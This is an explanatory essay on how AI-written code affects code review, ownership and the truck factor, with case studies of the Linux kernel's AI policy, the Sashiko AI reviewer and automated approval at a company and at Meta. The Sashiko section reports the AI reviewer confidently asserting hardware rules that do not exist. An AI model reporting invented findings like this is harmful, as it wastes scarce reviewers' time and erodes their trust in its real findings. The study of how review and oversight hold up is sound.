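The two methods disagree, so the apparent benefit of coverage depends heavily on the analysis used. In Qt 5.1, full coverage was associated with far fewer buggy components, but the regression found no significant link. In ITK, components with full coverage were more likely to have bugs, perhaps because components that developers rarely change have little to review and few new bugs.

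The results for participation looked stronger. Among components with full coverage, those with more undiscussed changes had more bugs in all three releases with enough data. In Qt 5.0, the regression predicted five bugs in an otherwise typical component if at least 84% of its changes had only their own author's approval. However, McIntosh and colleagues rounded every fraction up, so a prediction of one bug could mean a tenth of a bug. Their extended analysis, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), also covered reviewers' expertise and again found that poorly reviewed code had more bugs.

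In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated the extended analysis on Qt data from McIntosh, then applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The effect of review changed from release to release and depended on which other factors they included. For Qt 5.0, their model accounted for 62% of the variation in bugs with the review measures and 61% without them. A component's size, its earlier bugs and the number of people who had worked on it predicted bugs much more reliably. McIntosh discussed the results with them and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than those traditional factors.

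Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how all the measures depended on one another and found no direct link between review and later bugs. Changes approved without discussion were more common in files with many past bugs, and those files tended to have more bugs later. That could explain why approval without discussion seemed harmful.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the amount of discussion predicts code quality, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Developers had reviewed 10,003 of the 10,163 changes in Qt 5.0, so the studies mostly compared code that got a lot of review with code that got slightly less. If reviewers were more careful with risky code, that would also hide some of the benefit of review. The studies didn't cover what happens when a large project stops having people review its code, which is the more important question for teams that now let agents write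 and review it.

### Owners and failures in Windows

Evidence that ownership matters comes largely from Microsoft. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) compared measures of ownership with faults found before release and failures after it in Windows Vista and Windows 7. One measure was the share of a component's changes that its most active contributor made. Another was the number of minor contributors, who each made less than 5% of the changes. If one engineer made 120 of the 200 changes to the shop's delivery module, the module's ownership score is 60%, and anyone who made fewer than ten changes is a minor contributor.

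Both measures were related to both faults and failures. The usual explanation is that people who rarely work on a component don't know it well enough to change it safely. McIntosh and colleagues' results fit this, since components with more minor contributors tended to have more bugs in all four releases they studied. But the cause could also run the other way, because a component that keeps breaking attracts people from other teams to fix it. The earlier *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Windows Vista, the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse, and found the relationship in every project, but its strength varied. A later replication on open-source software raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality in general.

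These measures assume that whoever wrote the code knows it. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the measures rely only on who wrote each change, though developers also contribute by reviewing. Coding agents make the problem much worse. If an agent wrote 180 of the delivery module's 200 changes, the module would have an ownership score of 90%, even if nobody on the team could explain the code. If the agent worked through engineers' accounts, its changes would count toward the engineers' ownership, though they might not know the code.

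### How few people many projects depend on

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a codebase without anyone who knows it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub. For every file, they gave each developer who had worked on it a score:

3.293 + 1.098 (if they created the file) + 0.164 × their own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

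They counted a developer as an author of a file, meaning someone able to maintain it, if the developer's score for that file was at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score. They then removed developers one at a time, starting with the developer who had authored the most files, until fewer than half of the files had an author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed.

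Suppose Ana creates a file and never returns to it, and Ben later changes it five times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 − 0.321 × ln(6), or about 3.8, and Ben's is 3.293 + 0.164 × 5, or about 4.1. Both count as authors, even if Ana forgot the code years ago. A developer on a project in the survey said that the original author of old enough code has to approach it almost as a newcomer would.

The truck factor was one for 34% of the projects and two for another 31%. Linux had the highest, 57, even with its device drivers left out. The estimates are sensitive to what counts as part of the project. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that users had contributed, and two when the recipes were left out.

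Avelino and colleagues also asked the projects' developers whether losing the people identified in the study would cause trouble, and got usable responses from 62 projects. Developers of 24 projects agreed that it would, those of six partly agreed and those of 27 disagreed. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over. That had already happened in two projects. In one, some problems went unresolved for a long time before a new maintainer volunteered. In the other, good documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers eased the transition. A third project, written mostly by a GitHub employee, was almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it.

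*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) uses this method of estimating truck factors partly because it had been the most accurate of three in a comparison. But a low truck factor is better read as a warning than as a prediction that a project will fail.

Avelino and colleagues asked what would reduce the harm from losing key developers, and documentation was by far the most common answer, with 36 mentions. Naur would have disagreed, because he thought documents could never contain all of a program's theory. The two projects that survived are too few to settle the question, and in one of them newcomers could learn from people as well as documents.

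The survey also shows that dependence on one or two people was common long before AI. A team whose code only an agent has worked on may have a truck factor of zero, but many human teams would have reached zero if one person had resigned.

### What reviewers learn

Review is one of the main ways to raise the truck factor, and Google adopted it partly for that reason. The early employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues in an interview that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand. Another aim was to have more than one person familiar with each piece of code. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. *Critique*, a chapter by Google engineers about the company's review tool, still gives readability and ease of maintenance as the main goal.

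Sadowski and colleagues found some signs that this works. Developers in their first year at Google got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving developers, perhaps because reviewers were teaching them, or because they needed more correction. As developers gained experience, the number of files they had edited or reviewed also grew well beyond the number they had edited. Developers don't necessarily understand the files they review, though, and the researchers left open how much reviewing improves their fluency with the code.

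At Microsoft, all but one of the developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning, unprompted, as a reason for review. One senior developer said that a reviewer who still knows nothing about an area after reviewing it could have done a better review. Yet only 12 of the 570 comments explicitly pointed an author to something to learn from, and only 8% of programmers ranked knowledge transfer as their main reason for reviewing. Bacchelli and Bird acknowledged that they had people's accounts of this benefit but no "hard evidence". Much of what a reviewer learns would not appear in the comments.

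The claim that review teaches people is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is largely self-reported. The claim that automated review can't fully replace this benefit needs less evidence, because a person who never looks at a change learns nothing from it. An automated reviewer might catch more bugs than a tired colleague, and its clear explanations could teach the author something, but the team would still lack a second person who had worked through the code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers acknowledge this risk in their own automated review system.

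Asking people to review much more is not an easy alternative. In earlier research that Houck reports, developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their working time on review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. Google's developers were already spending close to that in 2016.

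## The Linux kernel before and after AI-written patches

The Linux kernel's developers propose, discuss and approve patches on public mailing lists, so anyone can see what happened when AI-written code arrived. The kernel is also a harder test of ownership and review than a company, because its contributors work for more than 200 employers or for none, and nobody can order a reviewer to work faster.

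### How a patch reaches Linus Torvalds

Kernel developers divide the code into subsystems, such as networking, memory management and hardware drivers. For each subsystem, a text file named MAINTAINERS lists its folders, the people responsible for it and the mailing list where they discuss patches. A script reads this file and prints the addresses to which a given patch should be sent.

Suppose a laptop loses its Wi-Fi connection whenever it wakes from sleep. A user who can program traces the fault to the driver and emails a patch to the driver's maintainer and the mailing list. Anyone on the list can object or ask for changes, and a reviewer who is satisfied replies with a "Reviewed-by" line. The driver's maintainer then adds the patch to their own copy of the kernel. The wireless maintainer collects patches from several such copies, the networking maintainers collect from the wireless maintainer,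 and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux in 1991 and still has the final word, collects from the networking maintainers. Torvalds takes in most new work during a two-week "merge window". Developers then spend about seven weeks fixing bugs, with a new release candidate each week (7.3-rc2 is the second candidate for version 7.3), before the final release. Torvalds can't read every patch, so in most cases he decides whether to trust the maintainer who sent it.

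The author and each maintainer who handles the patch add a line that begins "Signed-off-by", with their name and email address. Torvalds introduced this line in 2004, when the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained its code. People who sign off certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code and may release it under the kernel's licence, or that they received it from someone who certified the same. The certificate covers only the right to contribute the code, so someone can honestly sign off a patch that is wrong or that they don't understand. But whoever later finds a bug can use the lines to see who wrote the patch and which maintainers let it in.

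The kernel's most important interface is the one it offers to ordinary programs, such as browsers and databases. Torvalds has long insisted that a new kernel must not break a program that worked on the old one. Kernel developers normally have to preserve even undocumented behaviour if programs rely on it, which amounts to accepting Hyrum's law. There is no such guarantee for interfaces inside the kernel, which a developer can change at any time as long as they also fix all the kernel code that uses them. A reviewer can find that code by searching the repository, but can't search every program that runs on Linux, so spotting a patch that would break one often takes experience of past failures.

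### Patches and reviews in 2025

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and edits the news site LWN, publishes statistics on each release. *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025) reports 14,639 changes from 2,057 developers, or about 230 changes a day. *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025) reports similar figures for the next version. Version 7.0 still had a normal number of changes but an unusual number of developers, according to *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026).

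| Version | Release | Changes | Developers | First-time developers | Changes with a "Reviewed-by" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 | 51.4% |
| 6.17 | September 2025 | 13,089 | 2,038 | 298 | 53.6% |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 | 54% |

Even before AI-written patches were common, nearly half of all changes had no "Reviewed-by" line. Those changes may still have been examined, because the maintainer who accepts a patch is supposed to check it and may record only a sign-off. Recorded reviews depended heavily on a few people. In the 6.17 cycle, Simon Horman reviewed nearly four patches a day, and the ten busiest reviewers accounted for about 15% of all review credits.

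The statistics are much less useful for judging quality, because kernel bugs can take years to surface. In 2022, LWN compared how many bugs each version introduced and fixed, and fixes seemed to outnumber new bugs from version 5.0 onward. When Corbet repeated the comparison in 2025, developers had found more of the old bugs, and fixes outnumbered new bugs only from version 5.8. The newest versions always look cleanest because their bugs have had the least time to appear. Researchers will probably have to wait until around 2030 to tell by this method whether the patches of 2026 made the kernel worse.

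### The AI policy and the "Assisted-by" tag

In August 2025, Corbet wrote that there had been no flood of AI-written patches for memory management "yet". Later that year, the Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 invited kernel developers, discussed what to do if one came. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the outcome was that a human had to be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer now at Nvidia, wrote this up in December in the patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, and the policy shipped with version 7.0 the following April.

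The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. This is more than the certificate requires, since a submitter who never read the code has broken the policy even if the code is legal. Maintainers have no direct way to check whether a submitter has read the code.

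The policy also called for contributors to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" that named the AI tool and model version. In a July email, *Re: coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for the line. Developers could find the patches made with a particular model if a court ruled against it on copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either use would ever matter.

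Few people complied at first. Only 31 of the 14,251 changes in version 7.0 had the tag, as did 105 of the more than 12,000 changes then waiting for version 7.1. By the first release candidate of 7.2, in the summer, the count had reached 706, about 5% of the total. Some of that growth must come from people learning about the rule, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI use was growing. The repository also had fewer tags than people submitted, because at least one maintainer was removing them before accepting patches, as Corbet noted in the discussion of Brauner (2026), *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*.

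That patch came from Christian Brauner, who objected that naming models gave their makers free advertising in the kernel's permanent history. He proposed the line "Assisted-by: LLM" instead, and Corbet accepted the change in July. This made the tag easier to use but defeated both purposes Corbet had recalled, since nobody could use it to find the patches written with a particular model.

Reviewers could still use the shorter tag to identify patches that might need a different kind of attention. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended it on those grounds in July in the email thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, saying it was already useful for many patches in the subsystems he looks after. Corbet thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

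### Whom the October decision covers

The 2026 Maintainers Summit met in Prague on October 8 and agreed to drop the tag. The fullest press account is Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). By then about 10% of the changes in version 7.3 (1,884 of 18,533) had the tag, but one maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash. Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag might put people off using the tools. Shuah Khan, another maintainer, still found the tag useful, but most attendees did not.

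On October 9, Levin emailed the mailing list a patch that deletes the requirement to disclose AI-generated code, for first-time contributors as well as maintainers. The requirement, as worded in the patch *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, had applied to anyone who used "any sort of advanced coding tool" to create a patch. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) and a French report, *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA*, have misleading headlines that suggest only maintainers are exempt. The headlines may have gone wrong because maintainers made the decision.

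Contributors are still asked to disclose their use of code-generating tools, despite what "without declaring it" implies about the decision. The request is in a separate document on generated content, as a July email in the earlier thread had pointed out. Levin's revised patch left that document alone, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The suggestion at the summit was that contributors disclose in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. By then, Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing the tag. Levin's patch had not yet merged on October 16, but the online copy of the AI policy no longer has a section on attribution.

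A cover letter gives reviewers the information when they need it, but it doesn't become part of the change's permanent description, so it is much harder to use for counting AI-assisted patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, complains that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code was the cause. That is a fair complaint about the decision, but the tag would not have helped much. With perhaps most AI-assisted patches untagged, comparing bugs in tagged and untagged code would have meant comparing the work of people who follow rules with a mixture of everyone else's.

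### How much of the growth comes from AI

Linux 7.3 had a record 18,533 changes shortly before its release, 30% more than version 7.0 six months earlier. In September, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large early release candidate, according to *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026).

The tags don't show whether the joke was right. Version 7.3 had 4,282 more changes than 7.0, so the 1,884 tagged ones would account for less than half of the increase even if all of them depended on AI. The rest could be untagged AI-assisted patches or have nothing to do with AI. Airlie's 90% is a guess about how many developers use AI, and it would include someone who used a model only to polish the description of a hand-written patch.

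It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from repairs to old code and how much from new features. The best clue is Torvalds's statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, crediting AI-made fixes with most of the progress in a recent kernel. According to the same article, BPF, the subsystem that lets small programs run safely inside the kernel, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But "most of the progress" isn't a count, and BPF is only one of many subsystems. Developers who repair a bug normally add a "Fixes" line naming the change that introduced it, so counting the changes with both that line and an AI tag would give a minimum number of AI-made repairs in 7.3. This method won't work for later versions because the tag is being dropped.

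The division between fixes and features matters for oversight because a fix is usually easier to judge. The submitter can supply a small program that triggers the bug, and the reviewer can run it to check that the patch stops the crash. The surrounding code also often has an owner who already knows it. A new driver, by contrast, might add 10,000 lines that no person has ever understood. But many small fixes can together ruin a design, as small additions did to Naur's compiler, so a maintainer who sees hundreds of correct-looking fixes from strangers has to watch for that too.

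The AI policy now requires more work on each fix before a maintainer sees it. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it and stop if the bug is not real. It must then write a repair, check that it works, and state plainly anything it could not build or test. The Linux kernel documentation requires a repair in nearly all cases, on the ground that an assistant able to find a bug can almost always fix it. Only a person may send the fix. These rules move work from the maintainer to the submitter's machine, which is sensible when maintainers' time is scarcer than machine time.

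### The strain on reviewers

To put a "Reviewed-by" line on the same share of changes in version 7.3 as in 7.0, reviewers would have had to review about 10,000 changes instead of 7,700. These figures understate the load because people also have to read the patches they reject, which no release statistics include.

Some rejected patches now take up more of reviewers' time than they used to. In a social media post, Corbet described a newcomer who sent many machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions, and the newcomer never replied. In the past, someone who had written that many pages would have cared enough to defend them. Corbet sees the difficulty of getting patches accepted as partly an "are you serious?" test, and he worries that people who submit code they did not write and probably don't understand will not stay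 to fix it.

A long, careful patch used to be evidence that its author had put in weeks of work, and a person who had done that was likely to answer questions. An agent can produce the same patch in an hour, so reviewers now have to find out by other means whether a committed person is behind it. They can ask the contributor questions, but Corbet has heard of maintainers who found that a contributor was just passing their questions to a model and sending back the answers.

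By August the networking maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", according to an email that davidgerard quoted on social media. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) attributes the email to Jakub Kicinski, one of those maintainers. A reviewer of memory-management patches gave up the role. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the reviewer as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". In August 2025, Corbet had described the memory-management subsystem as not yet flooded.

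One resignation and one email are only anecdotal evidence, and kernel maintainers complained of overwork long before AI. The 7.0 figures showed no fall in the share of changes with recorded reviews, but they predate most of the growth in patches.

### Sashiko, the AI reviewer

Kernel developers have responded to AI-written patches partly with AI reviews. Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, announced the most widely used AI reviewer, Sashiko, on March 17, 2026. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) describes how it works.

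1. Sashiko collects every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others.
2. It gives the patch to a language model, at first Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with written instructions known as review prompts. Chris Mason, another kernel developer, began the collection of prompts, and many subsystems have their own. They contain facts that a reader can't easily get from the code, such as an order in which certain steps must happen.
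3. The model examines the patch in several stages, each from a different angle, in rough imitation of a human reviewer.
4. Sashiko publishes the findings on a website. At launch, its developers were working on sending them by email to subsystems that asked for this, with a choice of writing only to the author, to the maintainers or to the whole list.
5. The author and the maintainers decide what to do about them.

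Gushchin used an AI coding tool to write most of Sashiko, the kernel's AI reviewer. Google pays for Sashiko's computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had repaired and traced through "Fixes" lines. It found 53%, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, as Gushchin pointed out, so the test shows that Sashiko adds a good deal to human review. But people may still catch many bugs that Sashiko would miss, and the test can't measure this because bugs caught in review never enter the kernel and so never get a "Fixes" line.

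False alarms are harder to count, because someone has to establish that nothing is wrong with the code. Gushchin read a number of Sashiko's reviews and judged that it was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. Gushchin also asked for a set of patches known to be correct, so that Sashiko could be tested properly.

Some maintainers are less satisfied. Fuad Tabba, also at Google, wrote the review prompts for two difficult subsystems: the kernel's support for arm64, the processor design in most phones, and KVM, which runs virtual machines. In the talk proposal *Citation Needed* (2026), Tabba agrees that Sashiko finds real bugs there but says it also confidently reports violations of hardware rules that do not exist. Marc Zyngier, who maintains the KVM code for arm64, complained that an agent that gets "creative about specifications" is especially annoying because its reports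 are plausible enough that someone has to spend time disproving them.

Tabba thinks a finding like that does more harm than a missed bug. That can't be true of every bug, since a flaw in KVM could let one customer of a cloud company read another's data. But if one in ten of the changes in version 7.3 had drawn an invented finding, and each finding took half an hour to disprove, the work would take more than 900 hours in one release cycle, enough to occupy over two people full time. It would fall on the few people who know the hardware manuals well enough to do it. If they started to ignore Sashiko, they would miss its real findings too.

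The networking maintainers' remedy for hallucinations is to have several leading models review each patch, with a budget and access that Meta provides. Kicinski writes in his email that this removes some of them. It should work well on errors that one model makes at random, because the others are unlikely to make the same ones, but less well where public information about the hardware is scarce, since all the models may make the same wrong guess.

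### Whether corrections last

Levin has raised a deeper objection to replacing people with models, which is that a person learns from a reviewer's corrections and sends a better patch next time, whereas a model makes the same mistake again. The review prompts offer a test of this argument because maintainers can record corrections in them. If Sashiko makes up a hardware rule and the maintainer adds the correct one to the prompt, every later review of that subsystem will start with the correct rule.

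In some ways this is better than a human memory, because the correction takes effect for every patch at once and isn't lost when an employee changes jobs. Tabba reports that the arm64 and KVM prompts catch real bugs. But one claim in them was false from the start, and another became false when someone changed the code it described. At the time of the proposal, the prompts were kept outside the kernel's repository, nobody was officially responsible for them, and nothing checked that they were right.

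Tabba proposes managing the prompts the way kernel developers manage code. Each subsystem's prompt would have a named owner in the MAINTAINERS file, who could be someone other than the code's maintainer. Every claim in the prompt would cite the hardware specification or the source code. Every rule would come with a real patch whose correct verdict is known, so that anyone could rerun the review and check that the rule still works. Tabba admits that no mechanical check can ensure that a model given the right information will produce the right verdict.

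Levin's argument is too strong as a claim about repeated mistakes, because a model can stop making a mistake once somebody has written the correction down where the model will read it. Kernel developers are doing something similar for the agents that write patches. Their AI policy now instructs an assistant to read all the contribution guidelines before it starts. Corbet had noticed that contributors' models didn't seem to read them.

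The argument is much stronger as a claim about people. Explaining to a newcomer why a patch is wrong has traditionally served both to fix the patch and to train someone who might later review patches. A correction in a prompt file serves only to fix the patch. And if the newcomer pastes the reviewer's explanation into a chatbot and sends back the result, the reviewer has spent time explaining without training anyone.

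### Who answers for a patch

The rule that a named person answers for every patch remained in place through 2026. Torvalds defended it in October while attacking proposals to restrict AI, and said that contributors should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. That principle is hard to fault. It is stricter than the sign-off, which certifies only where the code came from, but also much harder to enforce. Maintainers can reject a patch or ignore its author in future, but they can't discipline a stranger, and they often don't know who the stranger works for. Between versions 6.16 and 7.0, the share of changes from developers whose employer LWN could not identify rose from 8.8% to 11.7%.

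If the author of a patch disappears, the maintainer who accepted it is left to answer for the code. This was already true when people wrote all the patches, but it matters more now that the author may never have understood the code.

A patch series from Torvalds shows kernel review working about as well as it can. He had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improve how the kernel handles many processors reading the same file at once. According to Slashdot, Claude wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under Torvalds's direction, and Torvalds ran the speed measurements, which showed a 23-fold gain in an artificial test. Within days of the October 13 posting, reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. Another developer, Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already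 worked on the same problem, took over the patch series. Torvalds knew the kernel better than almost anyone, but the patch still needed other people who understood that part of it. Few patches get that much expert attention, and one from an unknown contributor would probably have waited longer for it.

Torvalds wants to deal with the shortage of experienced reviewers by reducing the demand on them. LPAR quotes LWN's report of the summit, where he said it was time to make it harder for newcomers to contribute code and to stop spending years teaching them how. Corbet asked whether the cost of the AI tools that Torvalds relies on would shut out bright beginners. Torvalds replied that the project wants only serious developers, and that being serious includes having enough resources. Making it harder to contribute would relieve the maintainers quickly, and it might restore some of the "are you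 serious?" test that has been weakened by patches that take little effort to write. But it could also reduce the supply of experienced reviewers, who have usually learned by sending in patches and having a maintainer explain what was wrong with them.

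## Pull-request records of who reviews AI-written changes

Code-review records at companies and on GitHub are fuller than those on the kernel's mailing lists. They list who wrote, commented on and approved each change. Researchers can use them to count how often a person responded to AI-written code before it merged, and how often only another AI system did. The records can't show whether someone who approved a change had read the code.

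### A company where AI came to write most changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer per month. The company set no limit on the use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

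Changes that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90% of the total. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, and estimated that the tools raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase was part of a company-wide trend that they could not attribute to a specific cause.

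The number of changes at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who still read everything would have had roughly three and a half times as many lines to read.

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from 39% of changes to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves without commenting, stayed at about half of changes. There were 310 changes in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, so these shares correspond roughly to the following numbers of changes.

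| Most that any person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing on record | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

Careful review grew, with people commenting on about two-thirds more changes than before, but it grew far more slowly than the code. As more work arrived, the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, which looks like a limit on attention.

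Google's reviewers approved most changes without comment even when people wrote all the code, so silent approval is not new. The changes in the last row depart further from past practice because they merged or closed with no sign that anyone but the author had looked at them, and the author may not have looked closely either if AI wrote the change.

When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. The fall in human review therefore affected hand-written code too, so a company that adopts agents for some of its work can end up with less human review of all its code.

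Among changes that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered in 2026, but only because more changes were merged without a substantive review. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

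### What the revert rate can miss

None of this visibly increased failures, and the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after an AI-written change, the same developer was about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than in the week after another change. But they were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

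He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human review. If reviewers had been the main thing preventing immediate breakdowns, reverts should have jumped. Tests and AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or people may never have caught many such faults.

The share of changes that engineers revert understates slow damage, partly because output is growing. Suppose engineers eventually undo 2% of all changes, but take six months to notice each fault. If output grows 3.1-fold in a year, it grows about 1.8-fold in six months, so this month's reverts, which come from a smaller past output, equal only 1.1% of this month's changes. The true fault rate could rise from 2% to 3.5%, and reverts would still equal only 2% of this month's changes. Growth has little effect on the figure for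 faults that engineers notice within a day or two, so the measure works best for the failures that are easiest to see.

Engineers can also repair a fault by writing new code instead of undoing the old. Agents make that easier, which could lower the revert rate even if the number of faults doesn't fall. The company's records contain some evidence of this. He and colleagues estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs, which would be good news, or repairing new ones. They also sorted changes largely by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which may exaggerate the difference.

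Some harms would not lead to a revert or a quick fix. A security flaw can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. If an agent writes a fourth version of a function that already exists in three places, everything may work until someone has to change all four. A team can gradually lose its understanding of a module, and nothing may fail until it needs that understanding. The company's records stop in April 2026, only months after AI began to write most of its changes, which is too soon for much of this harm to appear.

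### How Meta approves changes without a human reviewer

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined as reviewers fell behind. Meta has instead tried to choose which changes can go without human review. Its developers were each submitting 51% more changes than a year earlier, and Meta attributes over 80% of the increase to agents. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

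Suppose one of Meta's agents deletes a function that no other code uses. The agent works from a runbook, a prompt that an engineer wrote for one type of task, in this case removing dead code. RADAR handles the change as follows.

1. It checks whether the change is eligible. The runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in Meta's live services), few reverts and few rejections by people. It must not have reached its daily limit or be on a list of banned runbooks.
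2. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For trusted runbooks, only changes in the safer half of all those at Meta can continue. For other agents, the default limit is the safest fifth.
4. A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. It can accept the change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security flaw disqualifies the change.
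5. Deterministic checks, such as automated tests, must also give an acceptable result.
6. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If it fails at any stage, RADAR sends it to a human reviewer.

RADAR handles two other kinds of change differently. If a script makes exactly the same kind of edit everywhere, engineers approve the script once and RADAR doesn't have a language model read each result. For changes that people submit, the default limit is much stricter and admits only the safest 5%. An author whose change passes can merge it at once and have a person review it afterwards, though a further set of checks can cancel that review.

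By the time of the report, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and led to incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Changes that RADAR reviewed also spent 35% less time in review than those that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues report that the median time from submission to completion fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that other changes took over four times as long.

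Selection alone might explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference, because RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. These ratios therefore don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues say, as an example, that the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores might include 60% of those that cause incidents. Imagine 100,000 changes, of which 100 cause incidents. The riskiest 10,000 would cause 60 of the incidents and the other 90,000 would cause 40, so the risky group's incident rate would be 13.5 times as high, whoever reviewed the code. RADAR usually excludes far more than the riskiest 10%, and it also filters changes by the type of edit and the runbook's record.

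Adams and colleagues give one pair of ratios for changes by agents, scripts and people combined, although a script that renames a function makes a very different kind of change from an agent that rewrites one. They calculate the rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including over 200,000 that it did not merge itself. They acknowledge that changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR and that the ratios are not causal estimates.

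A fairer test would send human reviewers a random sample of the changes that passed every stage. Meta used a weaker test, in which experts examined each incident caused by a RADAR-reviewed change and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is reassuring, but it relies on employees judging their own company's system in hindsight.

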